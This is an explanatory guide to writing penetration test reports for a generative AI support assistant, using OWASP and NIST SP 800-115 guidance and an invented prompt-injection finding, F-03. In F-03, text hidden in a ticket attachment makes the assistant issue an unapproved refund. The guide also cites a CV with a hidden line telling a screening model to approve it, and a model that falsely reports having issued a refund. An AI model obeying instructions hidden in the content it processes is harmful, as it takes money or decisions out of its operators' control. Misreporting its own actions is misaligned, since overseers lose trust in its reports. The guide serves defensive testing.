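# How to structure a penetration test report for a generative AI system, using OWASP and NIST SP 800-115 guidance

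## What is tested and what the report is for

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a computer system. Hired testers or the owner's own staff look for weaknesses and then exploit them to prove that a real attacker could do the same. Companies now commission these tests for generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content on request. The owner uses the report to decide what to repair first and whether the system can stay in service in the meantime.

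Security testers commonly start from two public guides. Volunteers at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that offers free security guides and tools, maintain the *Web Security Testing Guide* (WSTG). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-115, the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* by Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), for federal agencies. Neither guide binds a private firm unless a customer's contract requires it. SP 800-115 is voluntary for organisations outside government, and the WSTG's *Reporting* chapter offers "only suggestions about one possible approach".

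### The system under test

In an invented example, a retailer runs a support assistant on its website. A customer opens a ticket, describes a problem and perhaps attaches a receipt or delivery note. The assistant replies and can issue refunds.

Its central component is a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a text one small unit, or token, at a time. The retailer rents the model from a provider. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on AI, describes this as the common pattern, in which a small number of general-purpose models support a wide range of applications and one organisation may train the model while another builds the product. The retailer sends text to the model over an API, the interface through which one program calls another.

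The retailer's developers built the rest of the system. They wrote a system prompt, which is a set of plain-language instructions placed before every conversation that describes the assistant's job and the returns policy. When a question arrives, software searches the help articles and order records and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The input also includes the text of any attachment. Filters screen incoming messages and outgoing replies.

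The assistant also has tools, which are pieces of conventional code that run when the model produces output in a set format. One tool looks up orders, and another issues refunds of up to 200 dollars each without human approval. Tools make the assistant an agent, a model-based system that takes actions. An agent works in a loop in which the model's output triggers an action and the result becomes part of the model's input for the next step.

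The system also includes ordinary software, such as a login page, a file store, a database and cloud accounts, which can fail in familiar ways. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing AI application at Microsoft that relied on an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a widely used video library. An attacker could upload a crafted video file to make the server send requests to internal resources that outsiders cannot normally reach. The developers fixed the flaw by updating the library and isolating it from the network. The paper also cites researchers who used the lengths of tokens in transit to reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Neither flaw was in the model itself, so testers who examine only the model will miss flaws of this sort.

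### Prompt injection and finding F-03

The weakness specific to these systems is prompt injection, in which input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, for example to override the system prompt or extract its text. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content the model processes, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call.

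David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate has hidden a line of text in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does. A human recruiter may never notice the line. An early version of OWASP's *LLM01* entry on prompt injection pointed out that the text need not be visible to people as long as the model processes it.

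The attack works because developers join their own instructions and somebody else's text into a single prompt. NIST likens this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C agrees that the two look alike but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed the same way. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep data separate from commands so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should focus on limiting what the model can do when an attack succeeds. A tester can then judge the potential damage by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every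 tool the model can call.

For the retailer, that means assuming that any customer can trigger a refund. The testers demonstrate this in finding F-03, in which instructions hidden in a ticket attachment make the assistant issue a refund that nobody at the retailer approved. (A finding is one numbered weakness in the report, with its evidence, rating and recommended fix.) Anyone who can open a ticket can attempt this, for up to 200 dollars each time.

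The label "indirect" fits F-03 a little awkwardly, because NIST calls an attack direct when the attacker is the system's main user, and a customer with a rigged receipt is arguably a main user. The route matters more than the label, because the instruction arrives in a document and a tester who only typed into the chat window would not have found it.

### Four tests with overlapping names

The retailer could have bought several other kinds of examination, most of which would have left F-03 undiscovered.

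A vulnerability scan is the cheapest type of assessment. An automated tool identifies the software on each machine and compares it with a database of known flaws. Scarfone and colleagues consider scanners a quick way to measure exposure to "surface" vulnerabilities, those that exist in isolation, but warn that they raise many false alarms and cannot detect weaknesses that appear only in combination. Penetration testers often begin with a scan. They then attack the weaknesses it finds to confirm that they are real, and look for combinations that give more access than any single flaw would. This work can damage live systems. It also takes skilled labour, so testers usually have time for only part of what a patient attacker might try.

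F-03 is a combination of this kind. A model that follows instructions in an attachment might be only a nuisance if all it could do was write replies. Many retailers might defend issuing refunds without human approval as a business decision. Together, the two allow text in an attachment to trigger a refund. A scanner could have flagged an old copy of FFmpeg on the retailer's server, but no database of known flaws has an entry for the way this retailer connected its model to its payments.

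A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule. Researchers can use it to compare models because every model gets the same inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, and that they reflect little of the setting in which a system is used. A provider's published safety score for the retailer's model would be the same whether or not the retailer had attached a refund tool.

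AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system, and it may cover harmful or unreliable output as well as security. Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users as well as attackers. Its members have posed as a person in distress in long conversations with a chatbot to see how it responded. They have also sent an image generator prompts about secretaries and bosses, 50 times each, and counted the genders in the pictures. Neither exercise involves breaking into anything, and a conventional penetration tester would probably have considered both out of scope. When red teamers do go after data or money, their work is nearly the same as a penetration test of an AI application.

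Buyers mix the terms up partly because of this overlap and partly because of the history of the phrase "red-teaming". CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, a 2023 article from a Georgetown University research centre, traces it from Cold War military exercises to cybersecurity, where a red team attacks a building or network as a real adversary would. AI developers then borrowed it. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to "red-team" eight language models, which mostly meant typing prompts to try to make them misbehave. CSET warned that definitions were likely to vary between organisations, so a model that has been red-teamed is not necessarily safe or secure.

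Sellers have since added to the confusion. Redfox Security's *AI Red Teaming vs AI Pentesting vs AI Safety* uses "AI pentesting" for a scoped security assessment of an AI system. In XBOW's *Red Teaming vs AI Pentesting*, the same phrase seems to mean testing that an AI carries out, whatever the target. OWASP's *AI security testing* uses "pentesting" only for conventional security testing and classes simulated attacks on the model as AI red teaming. The name of a test is therefore weak evidence of what the testers did. A retailer that orders "an AI pentest" could receive an automated attack on its website, a set of prompts sent to the model alone, or an attack on the whole application. Only the last would reliably reach F-03, which runs through the file upload, the model and the payment code.

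### Who reads the report, and to decide what

The report's readers have different decisions to make. OWASP's guidance calls for a report that appeals to both executives and technical staff. NIST SP 800-115 lists more recipients, from the chief information officer to the managers of individual systems, and says that one test may need reports in several formats.

Executives decide on budgets and whether the service keeps running. For F-03, they might switch off automatic refunds until the developers have a fix, and accept slower support in the meantime. They need to know what the weakness could cost the business, but not how it works.

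Engineers decide what to change and in which order. They need a full account of how each attack worked, including the attachment, the version of the system prompt and the tool call, because they must repeat the attack to tell whether they have stopped it.

Risk and compliance staff need to know whether the remaining risk is within what the company has agreed to tolerate, and whether a law or contract requires it to act or notify someone. They are also likely to return to the report a year later, since Scarfone and colleagues suggest using test results as a benchmark for tracking an organisation's progress.

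The customers who read the report are mostly other businesses. Shoppers will never see it, but a brand that sells through the retailer's site may want evidence that the assistant is secure before letting it handle the brand's orders. In the documentation for its *OWASP Top 10 Report*, the security company Ethiack recommends a separate document for prospective clients and auditors that omits the technical version's operational detail. The steps engineers need to reproduce F-03, for example, would let anyone who read them collect 200 dollars.

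### Where AI systems strain the conventional report

A conventional report relies on flaws behaving the same way each time they are tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe traditional security vulnerabilities as usually reproducible, explainable and straightforward to rate. Generative AI complicates this in three ways.

The same input can give different outputs because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software around it usually picks among them partly at random. The attachment behind F-03 may trigger a refund in one attempt and a refusal in the next. An engineer who tries it once and sees the refusal might mistakenly close the ticket. A single screenshot of a successful attack is enough evidence for most web flaws, but here it doesn't show how often the attack works. OWASP therefore tells testers to run each test multiple times.

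The model can also change without any change to the retailer's own code. It runs on the provider's computers, and unless the contract rules it out, the provider can retrain it or adjust its safeguards without notice. Some providers sell dated versions that a customer can keep using until the provider retires them. All security reports become outdated, and the sample disclaimer in OWASP's *Reporting* calls a test a "point in time" assessment and warns that the environment could have changed since. But the owner of an ordinary web application generally knows when it has changed, because the owner made the change, while the retailer may have no such warning. OWASP's partial answer is to test the model version and configuration that are in production and to rerun the tests regularly.

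A generative AI system can also cause harm through what it says. Most conventional findings concern something exposed or taken over, such as a customer database or an administrator's account. The support assistant can harm the retailer or a customer without any security breach, by inventing a returns policy or giving dangerous advice about a faulty heater. OWASP gives the example of a user who persuades a car dealership's chatbot to quote a price, and asks whether the quote would be legally binding, which server logs can't settle. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers harmful output by accident than when someone extracts the same words on purpose. They add that such harm is subjective and that judging it takes a detailed policy. The retailer therefore has to decide what its assistant must never say before the testers can call any reply a finding.

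## The OWASP testing guide: a report for executives and engineers

Once testers have a finding, they still have to get somebody to act on it. OWASP's WSTG says early in its reporting chapter that the quality of the testing is "completely irrelevant if the client can't understand your findings".

A penetration test doesn't fix anything by itself, and once the testers leave, the retailer has little more than their report. Fixing F-03 will probably require an executive to accept slower refunds and an engineer to change the payment code. If the report says only "indirect prompt injection leading to excessive agency", the executive may not realize that the shop is giving away money. If it says only that customers can trick the assistant, the engineer can't reproduce the attack. In either case, the problem isn't fixed and the retailer keeps losing money.

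Practitioners have seen milder versions of this. Sullivan (2025) recounts in *Why is this Finding on my Pentest Report?* that clients of the consultancy TrustedSec sometimes point to an entry and ask, "Why are you even reporting that?" In bug bounty programmes, companies pay outsiders for each flaw they report, and pwnii (2026) writes in *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with the YesWeHack Claude Kit plugin* that the triagers who check submissions reject those without verifiable evidence. Both accounts are anecdotes from security companies, and neither shows how many flaws go unfixed because of a bad write-up.

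The OWASP testing guide adds that a good report highlights the quality of the testing. Clear writing used to be at least some evidence of careful work, but pwnii warns that a language model left to write up a flaw can inflate its impact and invent details. A tester could now produce a fluent account of F-03 without ever having obtained a refund. A report still has to be readable, but readers should put more weight on the evidence than on the prose.

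### The chapter from front to back

OWASP's suggested report has an introduction, an executive summary, the findings and some appendices.

The introduction opens with a version table, which gives the number, description, date and author of each version. If the testers reissue the report after a fix, an engineer could be working from a copy in which F-03 is open while the head of support reads one in which it is closed. The table lets them tell the two versions apart. A table of contents follows, which helps readers find a single finding in a long report.

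The report then lists the testers, with their expertise and qualifications. Readers of an AI test should look for experience with language models, because a good web tester may never think of hiding instructions in a delivery note. Without the list, they can't judge whether the team was likely to try this attack.

The scope entry records the boundaries that the testers and the owner agreed on. The limitations entry lists whatever restricted the testing, such as forbidden areas, broken features, missing credentials, uncooperative staff or too little time. Without these entries, readers may assume that a part of the system with no reported findings is safe. If the retailer had excluded attachments from the test, the report would have omitted F-03 and looked the same as a report on a safe assistant.

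For the timeline, OWASP asks only for the duration of the engagement. The previous edition of the *WSTG*, version 4.1, had a schedule entry for when testing began and ended. Those dates are more useful here because they help an engineer work out whether the provider changed the model before, during or after the test.

The introduction ends with a disclaimer, which OWASP advises testers to have a lawyer check. OWASP's sample wording describes the report as a guide rather than a warranty and does not guarantee that the testers found every problem. Without the disclaimer, a brand deciding whether to sell through the retailer's site could mistake the report for a certificate.

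The executive summary explains why the business wanted the test, what the main findings could mean for its reputation or legal compliance, and how to stop the same problems from recurring. The security practitioner Lenny Zeltser warns in *Good Security Assessment Report* that most readers may not read past the summary, and that it often circulates beyond the group that commissioned the test. Without this summary, the people who control the budget would have to work out from a description of tool calls that the shop was losing money.

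After that, the findings summary lists each finding's number, title and risk level, usually in a table. Without it, readers must go through every finding to learn which is worst. In such a short list, a specific title like "Ticket attachment triggers unapproved refund" is clearer to both executives and engineers than "Prompt injection", which could describe a dozen findings.

The detailed findings are for the technical team, who should be able to understand, reproduce and fix each weakness from the text. A developer who knows only that an attachment caused a refund might block the one file the testers used and leave the weakness in place. OWASP suggests grouping findings where that helps, for example into external and internal access. The retailer might prefer to group them by route (chat window, attachments, ordinary software), since different developers may maintain each. In a retest report,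 this section can also cover the earlier findings and their current status.

The appendices can hold the test method, an explanation of the risk levels, output from the testers' tools and a checklist of the tests they ran. Without the explanation, each reader will interpret "High" differently. The checklist may be the only record of attacks that failed, so without it the next team may repeat them. OWASP advises testers to clean up the tool output before including it, and to encrypt the report so that only the intended recipient can use it.

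### The eight fields of a finding

OWASP lists eight pieces of information for each finding. F-03 would need roughly these entries:

| Field | What it holds | Entry for F-03 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference ID | A label for discussion and cross-references | F-03 |
| Title | The weakness in a few words | Ticket attachment triggers unapproved refund |
| Likelihood or exploitability | Ease of attack, existing exploit code, access needed, attacker's motive | Anyone who can open a ticket can try it, and the reward is cash |
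| Impact | The effect on the system | Loss of up to 200 dollars for each refund |
| Risk | A level from Informational to Critical | High, provisionally |
| Description | What the weakness is, how to exploit it and what damage may follow | The model follows instructions hidden in an attachment and calls the refund tool, and no employee checks the request |
| Remediation | Detailed steps to fix it, and missing security practices | Make the payment code refuse any refund that an employee has not approved |
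| Resources | Images, videos, outside guides or public vulnerability records | Screenshot of the refund record, and OWASP's entry on prompt injection |

In a real report, the description and remediation would run to a page or more and include the exact attachment, the tool call it produced and the steps to repeat the attack. The testers would mask any personal information or card details. OWASP lets them decide whether to add a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method of scoring severity, and notes that a score sometimes just adds complexity.

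The remediation entry specifies that the check belongs in the payment code because a developer who read only "require approval for refunds" might add that instruction to the system prompt instead. OWASP warns in its separate guidance on AI security testing that a control written only into a system prompt will not hold against injection.

References to outside guides need an edition as well as a title. In September, OWASP (2026) released a new Top 10 for LLM Applications, its list of the main security risks in such systems, so an entry number from an older list may no longer refer to the same risk. WSTG test identifiers can also change between versions, so OWASP asks report writers to include the version, as in WSTG-v41-INFO-02, the second information-gathering test in version 4.1.

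### Three editions of the guide

Version 4.1 came out in April 2020 and version 4.2 that December, according to OWASP's release notes. Version 4.2 is still the latest numbered release. The volunteers are now writing version 5.0, and the draft is public.

The table of contents in the draft of OWASP's *WSTG* divides the reporting chapter into "Reporting Structure" and "Naming Schemes", while version 4.2 leaves it undivided. Neither heading mentions AI. The draft's list of web tests doesn't include prompt injection either, although it does include malicious file uploads and payment functions, which are where F-03 starts and ends.

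The change from 4.1 to 4.2 had more effect on what a finding contains. Version 4.1 asked for the name of the affected item, along with screenshots and command lines showing what the testers did. Version 4.2 has no separate field for either. Testers can still include them in the description or under resources, but they have to remember to, so the 4.1 list is the better one to follow for evidence. Version 4.1 also left the risk calculation to the client's own risk specialists, who would use the report as one input. Under 4.2, testers assign a risk level to each finding themselves, which suits a retailer with no risk department.

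Engineers benefit most from evidence they can run again. ZAP (2026), a free scanner for web applications, added a script viewer to its browser extension in October. A tester can record browser actions as a script, then edit it, save it and replay it one step at a time. For F-03, such a script might log in as a customer, open a ticket and upload the attachment. The script would repeat the tester's actions, but the model might respond differently each time, so the engineer would need to know how many replays to expect before a refund appears. Version 4.2 of the testing guide has no field for that number.

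### How much of the form to keep

The OWASP testing guide describes its report format as a best fit for consultancies and possibly "overkill for internal or bug bounty reports". It advises readers to consider whether each recommendation would improve their report.

AppSec Labs' *Sample Web Application Penetration Test Report 2026* (2026), which the consultancy published to show clients what they would receive, is 132 pages long and is about an invented company. The executive summary starts on page 8, after the document control pages and an introduction to the firm. Some of that material is there because the client doesn't know the testers and has a contract with them. If the retailer's own security team had found F-03, its report could leave out the disclaimer and the list of qualifications, and probably the introduction to the team.

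Even a two-page internal report should keep the scope, the limitations and the details of each finding. The engineer who has to repeat the attack needs the same facts whether the testers were internal or external, and colleagues are at least as likely as clients to assume that the testers tried everything.

### What the form lacks for an AI system

The chapter, from a 2020 text about web applications, has no field for the model version, the number of runs or the attack success rate. A run is one complete attempt at one attack against one fixed configuration, and the attack success rate is the share of runs that succeed.

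A tester could fill in the eight fields identically whether the attachment produced a refund in 2 runs out of 50 or in 45. The likelihood field is the natural place for a success rate, but OWASP's suggested factors for it are ease of exploitation, working exploit code, the access an attacker needs and the attacker's motive, none of which would prompt a tester to count successful runs. The engineer would need that count to interpret a retest. Ten refusals in a row after a fix would be strong evidence that the fix worked if the attack used to succeed nine times in ten, but very weak evidence if it used to succeed one time in twenty-five.

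Testers can record the missing details about the system under test once, near the scope, unless something changed partway through. These details are the model's name and version, the system prompt version and the settings that control randomness. The number of runs, the number of successes and the rule for what counts as a success are also missing, and they belong with each finding because they will differ from one attack to the next.

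Testers can add them and still use OWASP's form. Dradis' *Penetration testing report*, a guide to writing these documents, covers a similar case, where a client's template has no field for reproduction steps. It advises putting the steps in the description or an appendix and never dropping them. Zeltser's *Security Assessment Report Template*, which draws on the WSTG for the structure of findings, has optional rows that testers add when they apply. One marks a finding as "confirmed" or, for unverified output from an automated tool, "potential". The report would still need a count of successful runs, because an attack that works in 2 runs out of 50 and one that works in 45 would both be marked "confirmed".

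The checklist in the appendix also needs additions, because a tester could complete every test in the WSTG without trying prompt injection. The documentation for Ethiack's *OWASP WSTG Report*, a report format organised by the guide's test categories, describes a section for findings that fit no category. F-03 might well go there. But a team that never looked for prompt injection would have nothing to put in that section, and a reader who saw that every category was clean might not notice the omission. The testers should therefore add AI attacks to the checklist by name, including any they did not try.

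### Bishop Fox's templates

On GitHub, where volunteers develop the WSTG, one user proposed adding ready-made descriptions of common findings so that testers wouldn't have to write the same ones repeatedly. Another doubted that these descriptions belonged in a testing guide and suggested a separate OWASP project.

*LLM Testing Findings Templates* (2023), from the security firm Bishop Fox, is a public collection of templates for reporting weaknesses found in language models. Its MIT licence lets anyone reuse and alter the files. A tester picks the template that matches the weakness, fills it in and passes it to whoever has to act on it. The templates cover individual findings, so a tester would still need OWASP's outline or something similar for the rest of the report.

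Bishop Fox's collection also covers "opportunities for usability improvement" as well as vulnerabilities, so a tester could use the same format to report that an assistant confuses customers or that it pays dishonest ones. This suits systems that can do harm without a security breach. The retailer would need to label the two kinds of finding clearly, or a complaint about confusing replies could take developer time away from F-03.

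The templates may partly fill the gap in OWASP's fields. According to Starlog's *BishopFox/llm-testing-findings*, an unsigned, second-hand article about the collection, the template for reporting a model's false statements has fields for temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), repeated attempts and statistical confidence. Bishop Fox's introduction to the collection does not mention these fields, so a tester should check the files before relying on them to record the number of runs.

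The collection's age also calls for care. As of November 2024, Bishop Fox had not changed it since February, and Starlog's article criticises it for omitting prompt injection that crosses between an agent's plug-ins. F-03 depends on a tool call. A tester who starts from one of these templates should make sure the finished entry includes the call to the refund tool and the payment record, because a conversation transcript alone would not prove that any money moved.

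## NIST SP 800-115: a report as the record of a planned assessment

Unlike OWASP's guidance, SP 800-115 has no report template. Its section on reporting fills about one page out of 80, and much of that page is about who will read the results and how they might use them. SP 800-115 recommends that an internal report include the test methodology, the results, the analysis and a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which is a tracked list of fixes with tasks, resources, milestones and completion dates. It doesn't specify an order for these parts or list the fields a finding should have.

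The guide affects the report mainly through the work that comes before it. A team that follows the guide will have a signed plan, a log of its actions and copies of its warnings to the client before it starts writing, and the report has to match them. The retailer would learn from OWASP's form what F-03 is and how to fix it. An outsider could also use NIST's records to check who authorised the test refunds, when the testers triggered them and whether they stayed within the agreed limits.

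The guide replaced SP 800-42, an October 2003 guideline on network security testing. Two of its four authors worked at NIST and two at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy. They wrote it for federal agencies, which had to test their security at least once a year under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002. An agency with that obligation needs to show others that it did the testing, which may be why so much of the guide concerns planning and record-keeping.

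### Four stages

NIST SP 800-115 divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers and the organisation agree on rules and goals, and management approves them in writing before any attack begins. During discovery, the testers gather information about the target and look for likely weaknesses, which they try to exploit in the attack stage.

Testers often learn something new about the system from an attack and then return to discovery. The retailer's testers might learn from an ordinary conversation that the assistant can issue refunds. They might then find that it follows instructions in an attachment, and go back to work out which tools those instructions can make it use.

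Reporting runs alongside the other three stages. The testers write the plan at the start. While they explore and attack, they keep logs and send periodic reports to administrators or managers. At the end, they describe the weaknesses, rate the risks and advise on fixes. Early record-keeping matters more for an AI system than for a website, because the provider may change the model before the testers notice they forgot to record a step.

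### The plan and the rules of engagement

NIST SP 800-115 recommends a plan for every assessment, regardless of who does the testing or how intrusive it is. The plan sets out the scope of the assessment, who may carry it out, the logistics, how testers should handle sensitive data, and what happens if there is an incident.

The scope lists the systems that the testers may attack and those they may not. The guide's example of an exclusion is a payroll database that the organisation considers too important to put at risk. Exclusions may limit what the testers can prove. If the retailer excluded its payment system, the testers could show that an attachment made the assistant request a refund, but not that any money moved.

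The plan also has to set out forbidden activities "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". For the retailer, "avoid disrupting customers" would be too vague, while "no more than 20 refunds, all to test accounts" would be clear enough.

The logistics include working hours, contacts and the addresses of the testers' machines, so that staff monitoring the network can tell the test from a real attack. The section on incidents defines an incident and identifies who can halt the test and who can restart it, for example if the testers find a real intruder.

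For a penetration test, an organisation may write rules of engagement in addition to the plan or instead of it. This signed document sets out what testers may do, to which systems, and when they must stop. It contains the same information as the plan and also authorises actions that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a system. The retailer presumably forbids staff and contractors to trick the assistant into paying out money, and the rules of engagement give the testers permission to do so.

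The guide includes a template for this document. It has seven parts: an introduction, logistics, communication, the target systems, the conduct of the test, reporting, and a signature page for at least the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management. The reporting part specifies which reports the testers will deliver, how often, and the minimum each must contain. The two sides can attach a report template of their choice.

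For an AI system, that reporting clause may be the most useful part of the guide. OWASP's form omits details such as the model version and the number of runs, and if a client waits until after the test to ask for them, the testers may not have recorded them. Before the test starts, the retailer can require the testers to record both.

Testers who need to depart from the rules should get permission, normally in writing, from whoever signed the rules. If 20 refunds were too few to show how often F-03 works, the testers could ask for a higher limit, and the report should mention the request.

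The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, has adapted SP 800-115. GSA's *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024) cites the guide, but GSA has its own templates for the rules of engagement and the report, and it takes its list of web tests from version 4.2 of OWASP's WSTG. A private company could combine the two guides similarly, using NIST's process to run the test and OWASP's fields to write up the findings.

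### Records from the test itself

Testers should log their actions step by step. If they keep the log by hand, each entry needs at least the date and time, the tester's name, an identifier for the tester's machine, an identifier for the target, the tool, the command and any comments. Scarfone and colleagues point out that this is slow and error-prone. Keystroke-recording software is easier but misses mouse clicks, and a tester would probably attach the file for F-03 by clicking a button. The guide's log has no field for the model version, which would have to go under comments.

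The log lets the organisation separate the testers' actions from a real attacker's. If the retailer's accountants notice a cluster of odd refunds, they can check which ones appear in the log and investigate the rest as possible theft. The log also protects the testers. If the assistant breaks down during the test, the timestamps help to show whether the testers caused it.

Testers should report a critical weakness to the person named in the plan as soon as they find it, rather than waiting for the final report. The guide's example is an attack that gives them administrator rights on a critical system. F-03 would probably qualify too, since any customer could use it to take money. For less urgent news, SP 800-115 suggests regular updates. In a month-long penetration test, these might be weekly meetings, plus daily reports while the attacks are under way.

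Early warning creates a problem because administrators who hear about a weakness often want to fix it at once and have it retested. NIST SP 800-115 calls this admirable but says they should follow the organisation's normal change-approval process. Under GSA's stricter rule, once its testers report a high-risk weakness, the system's owner agrees not to modify the system until the assessment ends or the testers approve.

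GSA's rule keeps the target stable, so results from the last week describe the same system as results from the first. But it would be a bad rule for the retailer if it left refunds open to theft for a month. The retailer could write an exception into the rules of engagement that lets it switch off the refund tool immediately. The report would then need to give the time of the change, because every later attempt at F-03 would fail even if the model were still as easy to trick.

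### Analysis: false positives, categories and root causes

Most of the analysis takes place during the test. The testers have to remove false positives, categorize the remaining findings and determine what caused the weaknesses.

Scanners often raise false alarms, or false positives. Testers can check an alert by examining the system themselves or by running a second tool and comparing the results. Using a second tool is quicker, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that it may make the same mistake.

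GSA says that a penetration test, unlike a scan, should have no false positives, because testers report only weaknesses they have found. That assumption is less reliable with a language model. The assistant could reply that it has issued a refund without having called the refund tool, and a tester who believed the reply would report a theft that never happened. A second model reviewing the conversation might make the same mistake, so someone has to check the payment records to confirm F-03.

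An organisation may sort the findings using the categories in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls (safeguards), which groups controls into families such as access control and incident response. F-03 could go under access control, because the assistant can pay out money without anyone's approval, or under system and information integrity, which covers checks on input. The testers should pick one as the main category and use the same rule next time, or the retailer's yearly totals will shift just because the testers classified similar findings differently. A company that doesn't use SP 800-53 for anything else could reasonably choose simpler categories.

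A root cause is the underlying technical or organisational failure that produced a finding. Scarfone and colleagues give eight common ones:

- **Insufficient patch management**, such as late updates or updates that miss some of the vulnerable systems.
- **Insufficient threat management**, including outdated antivirus signatures, ineffective spam filters and firewall rules that don't enforce the organisation's policy.
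- **Lack of security baselines**, for example inconsistent settings on similar systems.
- **Poor integration of security into development**, which includes missing or unmet security requirements and flaws in the organisation's own code.
- **Weak security architecture**, such as security products that are outdated or cover too little, or systems placed where attackers can reach them more easily.
- **Inadequate incident response**, such as a slow reaction to the penetration test itself.
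- **Inadequate training**, both for users who fall for phishing and for administrators who set up weakly secured systems.
- **Missing or unenforced security policies**, which can show up as open ports, weak passwords or unauthorised machines.

The immediate cause of F-03 is that the payment code accepts any refund request from the assistant. Nobody at the retailer wrote a requirement that an employee approve refunds, so the root cause that fits best is poor integration of security into development. If the report mentions only the payment code, the developers may fix refunds and then, a month later, give the assistant a tool for changing delivery addresses that has the same flaw. A recommendation that addresses the root cause would have them review every new tool before release. NIST SP 800-115 calls for both kinds of recommendation, such as applying a particular patch and improving the patching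 process.

None of the eight root causes covers a model's inability to separate instructions from data. Testers could accurately add it to the list, but the retailer can't repair the model, so the developers will get more use from a root cause they can act on.

### Where the records go in the report

NIST SP 800-115 doesn't match each of these conventions to a part of the report, although it notes that the log can help in writing it. The retailer's testers might use the conventions as follows.

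| Convention in SP 800-115 | Part of the report | Example from the retailer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and management approval | Purpose and authorisation | To find out whether customers can misuse the assistant's tools |
| Assessment plan | Scope and method | Chat window, attachments and refund tool, using test accounts |
| Exclusion list | Limitations | The payroll system and real customers' tickets |
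| Rules of engagement | Appendix, with any approved departures | The signed rules and the later increase in the refund limit |
| Activity log | Timeline and evidence | An entry for every attempt at F-03, including the failures |
| Warnings and progress reports | Record of notifications | When the testers reported F-03 and when the retailer switched off the refund tool |
| Removal of false positives | Status of the finding | Confirmed against the payment records |
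| SP 800-53 family | Category of the finding | Access control |
| Root cause analysis | Cause and recommendation | No requirement for an employee to approve refunds |
| POA&M | Action plan | Tasks, resources, milestones and a completion date for the fix |

### The case for so much paperwork

All this takes time that the testers could spend on attacks. The main reason to do it is that someone who wasn't there can check the work. An auditor can compare the plan with the log. If the plan includes attachments and the log has no entries for them, the testers skipped them, even if the report lists them as in scope. If the log shows attacks on an excluded system, the testers broke the rules. With only an OWASP-style report, the auditor would largely have to trust the testers' account of their own work. A brand deciding whether to let the assistant handle its orders would have good reason to want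 this check, even if the retailer showed the full records only to an independent auditor.

The records also allow comparison over time. Scarfone and colleagues suggest tracking the types of weakness, how often each occurs and the average time to fix them. A different firm could follow the same plan next year and produce results that the retailer can compare with the old ones. Radack (2008) summarised the guide in a NIST bulletin, *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, and repeated its argument that a documented method makes assessments more consistent and helps new staff take over.

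These arguments are reasonable, but neither the bulletin nor the guide's case for a documented method includes figures showing that such tests find more weaknesses or lead to more repairs. An audit of the records also can't make up for a bad plan. If the retailer's plan had covered only the chat window, the testers could have followed it exactly, logged every keystroke and still missed F-03.

Comparison over time is harder for AI systems than for the networks SP 800-115 addresses. If the attachment works often this year and seldom next year, the developers may have improved the assistant, or the provider may have replaced the model. The retailer can only begin to tell these explanations apart if both reports give the model version. I still expect the record to be worth the effort for a system that can spend money, but much less so for a two-day check of a prototype.

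### What has aged

Some of the guide is now out of date. One appendix describes security tools that run from a CD, including a collection last updated in 2004. Another appendix recommends dialling nearly all of an organisation's telephone numbers at least once a year to look for unauthorised modems. Scarfone and colleagues also tell testers to encrypt their data in line with FIPS 140-2, a federal standard for encryption products. NIST has since replaced that standard with FIPS 140-3.

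The guide's reliance on IP addresses causes more trouble. Its plan and log both identify targets by IP address, the number that locates a machine on a network. This works for servers an organisation runs itself. But the retailer's assistant sends its requests to an address that the provider may use for many customers, and the same address could lead to a different version of the model next month.

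SP 800-115 contains nothing about language models and little about applications. Its appendix on application security is less than two pages long, and detailed advice on the subject is outside the guide's scope. Most of its categories of commonly exploited weakness concern operating systems and the way programs use memory and files. The category closest to F-03 is insufficient input validation, and the example given is SQL injection, a comparison that David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers dangerous.

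The rules on consent are much less dated. If part of a network belongs to another company, that company usually has to agree to the assessment plan in writing. SP 800-115 says much the same about systems that several organisations share. Both descriptions fit a rented model, so the retailer has to ask whether the model provider must agree to the test.

F-03 attacks the retailer's refund tool and wouldn't damage the provider's computers, but the attack text does pass through them. NIST SP 800-115 warns that a test over someone else's network can look malicious to the staff who monitor it and may break the network owner's rules. A model provider could also see the test as malicious or against its rules and suspend the retailer's account, which would leave real customers as well as testers without the assistant.

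A large provider is unlikely to sign a separate plan for every customer. Its published terms might serve instead if they permit the attacks the testers intend to use. The testers should keep a dated copy of those terms with the rules of engagement. If the provider hasn't given permission, they could follow GSA, which treats connections to third parties as out of scope until the third party agrees. GSA also requires system owners to notify cloud providers, internet providers and others on the same platform before anyone signs the rules. The retailer would need to take the same steps with its payment processor.

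### What NIST has published since

NIST's website still lists the September 2008 guide by Scarfone and colleagues and shows no revision. Packt's *NIST SP 800-115*, part of a book for practitioners, says the guide doesn't "get updated as often as we would like" but recommends it as a reference for building a test method.

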